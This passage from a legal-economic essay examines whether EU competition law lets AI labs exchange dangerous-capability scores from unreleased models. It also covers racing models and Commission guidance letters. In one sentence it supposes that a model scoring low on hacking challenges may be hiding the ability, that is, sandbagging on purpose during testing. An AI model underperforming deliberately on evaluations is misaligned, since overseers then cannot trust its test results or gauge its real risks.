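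A shared program for cyberattack tests would be the labs' equivalent of the carmakers' dosing software. Its engineers may need to know which programming interface each lab uses and how much memory the tests require, but not when either lab will test its next model or how that model scores.

Calling the scores themselves the purpose of the project would not solve the problem. A project that consists only of exchanging sensitive information has no separate lawful activity to which the exchange could be ancillary, so the labs would need another defence.

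### Danger scores under Article 101(3)

Suppose four leading labs agree that whenever an unreleased model crosses a danger threshold, its developer will send the model's scores to the others within a day. Even if an authority finds that this restricts competition, the labs can keep the arrangement if they prove that it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3).

The first is an objective benefit. The labs might show that recipients found the same danger in their own models weeks earlier than they would have without the exchange. The European Union note gives a favourable example, in which online marketplaces can protect their customers better by telling each other about sellers of counterfeit goods. Sharing scores could also help labs detect problems, but scores reveal more about the sharing lab's own products than a list of dishonest sellers reveals about a marketplace's.

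Customers must also receive a fair share of the benefit. The Commission's Horizontal Guidelines focus on customers in the affected market, but benefits to society can count when the people who benefit largely overlap with those customers. For example, preventing a model from helping to start an epidemic benefits AI customers along with everyone else. The benefit must at least make up for the customers' losses, and this can be difficult to prove.

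For example, suppose the exchange leads one lab to postpone a price cut, which costs its customers $20 million. Without the exchange, there is some chance of an accident that would cost the same customers $50 billion. If sharing scores reduces this chance by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected benefit is $50 million and the customers gain overall. If it reduces the chance by a hundredth of a percentage point, the expected benefit is only $5 million and they lose overall. Nobody can currently measure such small probabilities with confidence.

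Necessity is the hardest condition because the labs have so many other ways to share a warning.

| What the lab could do instead | What it might lose for safety |
|---|---|
| Describe the dangerous ability and how to test for it | Recipients might underestimate how strong the ability is |
| Send an anonymous warning through an independent body | Recipients could ask follow-up questions only indirectly |
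| Give the score only to an evaluator that works with all four labs | The evaluator might not have enough staff or access to compare the models quickly |
| Give the score only to the AI Office | The other labs would depend on the Office to warn them in time |
| Wait until the model is on sale | The warning could come too late for other models in training |

Labs could have a good reason to compare exact scores if they suspected one of them was testing badly. Suppose Lab A's model scores 58% on a set of hacking challenges, while Lab B's model, which is about as capable in other ways, scores 12%. Lab B's testers may have failed to bring out the ability, or the model may be hiding it. Lab B would learn much more from comparing the two scores than from a vague warning.

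An evaluator could compare the labs' scores and tell one lab only that its result looked implausibly low. To justify sharing scores directly, the labs would have to show that no suitable evaluator was available or that using one would take too long. They could also test whether exact scores help by giving some safety teams a general warning about old models and others an exact score, then comparing how many dangers each group found. If the teams with the general warning did nearly as well, the labs should stop sharing the scores.

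The last condition, that the firms must not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products, is probably easier to meet. Four labs that exchanged scores could still compete on price, speed and quality. The condition would be harder to meet if together they supplied nearly all the most capable models and their launches began to coincide.

The European Union note says that restrictions by object generally fail at least two of the four conditions. The labs might have a stronger case than most cartels on the first condition, but they would still be asking for a rare exception. They could not easily rely on a ready-made exemption either. Felstead quotes a 2023 EU regulation on joint research, which says such cooperation is most likely to bring progress if the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. For competitors, that regulation's exemption applies only up to a combined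 market share of 25%, which the leading labs probably exceed. Continuously exchanging scores also may not count as joint research.

### Racing with and without information

The first condition also assumes that labs become more careful when they know each other's results. Economic theory gives some reason to doubt this. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) found that developers' knowledge of each other's capabilities can increase the danger of an AI disaster. Felstead cites the paper for another of its points, that hostility between developers can increase the danger.

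In the model, several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit *μ*, and each team chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus *s* wins. The winner's *s* is the probability that its AI turns out safe.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

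Suppose two labs know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses precaution level *s*, the other lab can overtake it only by choosing less than *s* − *d*. Winning would then be worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to that lab, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most *d*/*e*. The leader chooses this level, or full precaution if *d*/*e* is more than 1, so it takes few precautions when its lead is small.

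If each lab knows only its own capability *c*, it can't adjust to the size of the gap. With two labs, the equilibrium level of precaution is *c*/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1. The table shows the probability of disaster when the labs are completely hostile (*e* = 1) and capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| Capabilities of Labs A and B | Each lab knows only its own | Both labs know both |
|---|---|---|
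| 1.5 and 0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| 1.5 and 1.4 | 25% | 90% |
| Average over all possible capabilities | 33% | 42% |

When Lab A learns that it is far ahead, it can take every precaution and still win, but when it learns that Lab B is just behind, it takes almost none. The second effect is larger on average, so exchanging information increases the risk from 33% to 42%. If neither lab knew even its own capability, both would take full precautions. Most of the danger in this example therefore comes from what each lab learns about itself, which competition law can't prevent.

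The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, the average risk would be 67% whether or not the labs exchanged information. If the exchange made the labs trust each other more, it could lower the risk. With capabilities from 0 to 2 and hostility halved, the risk is about 23% when both labs know both capabilities, compared with 33% when hostile labs keep their capabilities secret. This supports Felstead's argument for collaboration, but only if sharing scores reduces hostility.

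Another assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins, even if its lead is tiny. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this by using a model in which the leading team is more likely to win but can still lose. In their terms, a race is decisive if a small lead makes a large difference to the chance of winning. They find the same two effects of information, but sharing information usually makes the race safer than keeping it private, unless the race is highly decisive.

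Suppose a lab can turn a tie into a small lead by skipping a month of safety tests. If this raises its chance of winning from 50% to 95%, it will be tempted. If its chance rises only to 52%, the extra risk of a disaster is hardly worth it. So when a small lead matters less, learning that a rival is close does less harm, while learning that a rival is far behind can still make a lab more careful.

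It isn't clear which kind of race the AI labs are in. Customers can switch to another model, and the leading lab often changes within months, so a lead in the ordinary market is not very decisive. But a lab that fully automated its research might gain a lead that no other lab could overcome. Labs that believe this could happen have a stronger reason to hurry when they learn that a competitor is close behind or ahead, and the leading American labs are usually close to one another.

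In both models, the labs learn who is ahead. A lab can also learn from a real danger score that a certain kind of model is more dangerous than anyone thought, which should usually make the lab more careful. The models also leave out customers, regulators and most of the agreements companies might make with each other. They cannot prove to a court that sharing scores is safe or unsafe, but they suggest that labs should share information about a danger without revealing who is ahead. A lab that described the dangerous ability without giving its score would also have a better chance of meeting the necessity condition.

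### Waivers, guidance or the law as it stands

Hua and Belfield (2021) make the most detailed case that AI cooperation can comply with EU competition law. They examined fourteen forms of cooperation. Some were long-term promises, such as the one in OpenAI's charter or a "windfall clause" under which a company would give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. Others were near-term measures, including information exchange, common standards and mutual monitoring. They concluded that none of the fourteen should raise serious concerns if companies structured them carefully.

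That conclusion is convincing for standards and for many exchanges about technical problems. It is harder to apply to scores from unreleased models, because structuring such an exchange carefully may mean leaving out the score. Hua and Belfield assumed that both cooperation and competition law were worth preserving and looked for ways to reconcile them, without trying to weigh the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition. They also wrote before the Court closed the public-interest exception to restrictions by object, so labs should not rely on the older case law on that exception.

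Others want governments to do more. Felstead reports that Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. Felstead also proposes new American legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing. Constantin reports that when Amodei asked for a waiver, he wanted governments only to permit the discussions, and they would not have to take part.

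A waiver would remove one obstacle to sharing information, but it could also remove a useful check, because labs that have to justify each exchange have a reason to ask whether a safety team needs a particular score or date. A broad waiver for anything labelled as safety would cover exchanges that barely help safety, and might let labs ask each other how long they plan to wait before a launch. A narrower waiver would have to specify which information labs could share and with whom, which would make it similar to detailed guidance.

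The Commission generally leans towards the view that present law is enough. The *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) says that firms can reliably assess their own agreements under Article 101 in the vast majority of cases. That is reasonable for a lab that wants to report a flaw in a model already on sale. But the Commission was not writing about AI safety, and it recognises in the same notice that some cases raise questions existing law does not clearly answer. Sharing scores from unreleased models could well raise such questions.

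### Who to ask in Brussels

Labs that are unsure whether they meet the conditions of Article 101(3) can ask the Commission for a guidance letter, contrary to the summary of Constantin's September 2026 article, which says Europe "has nobody to ask". Constantin's claim that Europe has no waiver to grant is largely right, although a firm that meets the conditions has not needed an individual exemption since 2004.

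Under its 2022 notice on informal guidance, the Commission accepts questions from firms about an arrangement they already operate or have planned in reasonable detail. The question must be new or unresolved, and a public answer must be useful, for example because the products are economically important or the arrangement serves an EU priority. An exchange of results from dangerous-capability tests could probably meet both conditions. The Commission does not answer hypothetical questions, so the labs would have to describe the information, the recipients and the safeguards. They could first discuss the request informally and in confidence with DG Competition.

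The Commission can decline to answer a request, and it can use the information in it to start an investigation even if the labs withdraw the request. It also normally refuses if a European court or authority is already dealing with the same arrangement. The American lawsuit over the September statements would not trigger that rule.

A letter would give the labs useful but incomplete protection. The Commission says that in principle it will not fine applicants who relied on its letter in good faith, provided they gave accurate information and the facts have not materially changed. The Commission can still change its position. National courts and competition authorities may take the letter into account but do not have to follow it, so European customers could still sue for damages.

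The Commission had offered informal guidance since 2004 under an earlier notice, but *European Commission changes its policy on providing guidance* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2022) says the conditions were strict and hardly anyone benefited. In *The Revised Informal Guidance Regime Brings Little to the Table*, Ünekbas (2022) doubted that the new notice would improve much.

The Commission issued its first two letters under the revised notice in July 2025. According to Freshfields' *European Commission gives informal guidance on port equipment*, this was its first formal use of the procedure since 2004. One request came from the port operator APM Terminals, which wanted to buy electric container-handling equipment jointly with competitors (CDE Almería, *Commission issues guidance on sustainability deal to cut CO₂ emissions*). The other came from BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and ThyssenKrupp,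 which wanted to negotiate technology licences together (Crowell & Moring, *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector*). The three car groups had settled the *Car Emissions* case four years earlier, so a past infringement does not stop a company from getting guidance.

The Commission was satisfied with the ports plan as long as the operators kept to certain safeguards. Slaughter and May's *EC issues guidance on sustainability agreement to reduce CO2 emissions* lists a cap on the demand they could pool, freedom for each to buy on its own, and a ban on sharing more sensitive information than the plan strictly needed. The labs could propose similar safeguards, such as sending warnings only to safety staff, leaving out launch dates, and routing exact scores through an evaluator.

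Both letters concerned joint purchasing or licensing, so they give little indication of how the Commission would view an exchange of test results. The letters also took about six to seven months, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *First informal guidance letters on sustainability related agreements*, published on Mondaq. A lab could replace its best model twice in that time, so asking about one model's scores would make little sense. Before they have an urgent warning to send, the labs should ask about a standing procedure they could use for every future model.

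The Commission can move faster in an emergency. It issued a couple of comfort letters during the Covid crisis, as the Kluwer Competition Law Blog notes. In April 2020, it assured an association of medicine manufacturers that its members could cooperate to prevent shortages of hospital drugs. That letter is a closer precedent for AI safety than the one on buying port equipment, because the manufacturers were trying to prevent immediate harm to the public. But they were cooperating to supply more of their products, whereas labs that acted on each other's warnings might supply less, at least for a while.

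The Commission could also adopt a decision, which would be much stronger than a guidance letter because national courts may not rule against it. Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003, the main EU law on enforcing the competition rules, allows the Commission to decide that Article 101 does not apply to an arrangement, either because the arrangement does not restrict competition or because it meets the conditions of Article 101(3). The Commission can adopt such a decision only on its own initiative and when the EU's public interest requires it. As of October 2022, it appeared never to have done so, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog. Labs cannot formally apply for such a decision, but they could suggest one if the Commission convened them to discuss pacing, as von der Leyen promised.
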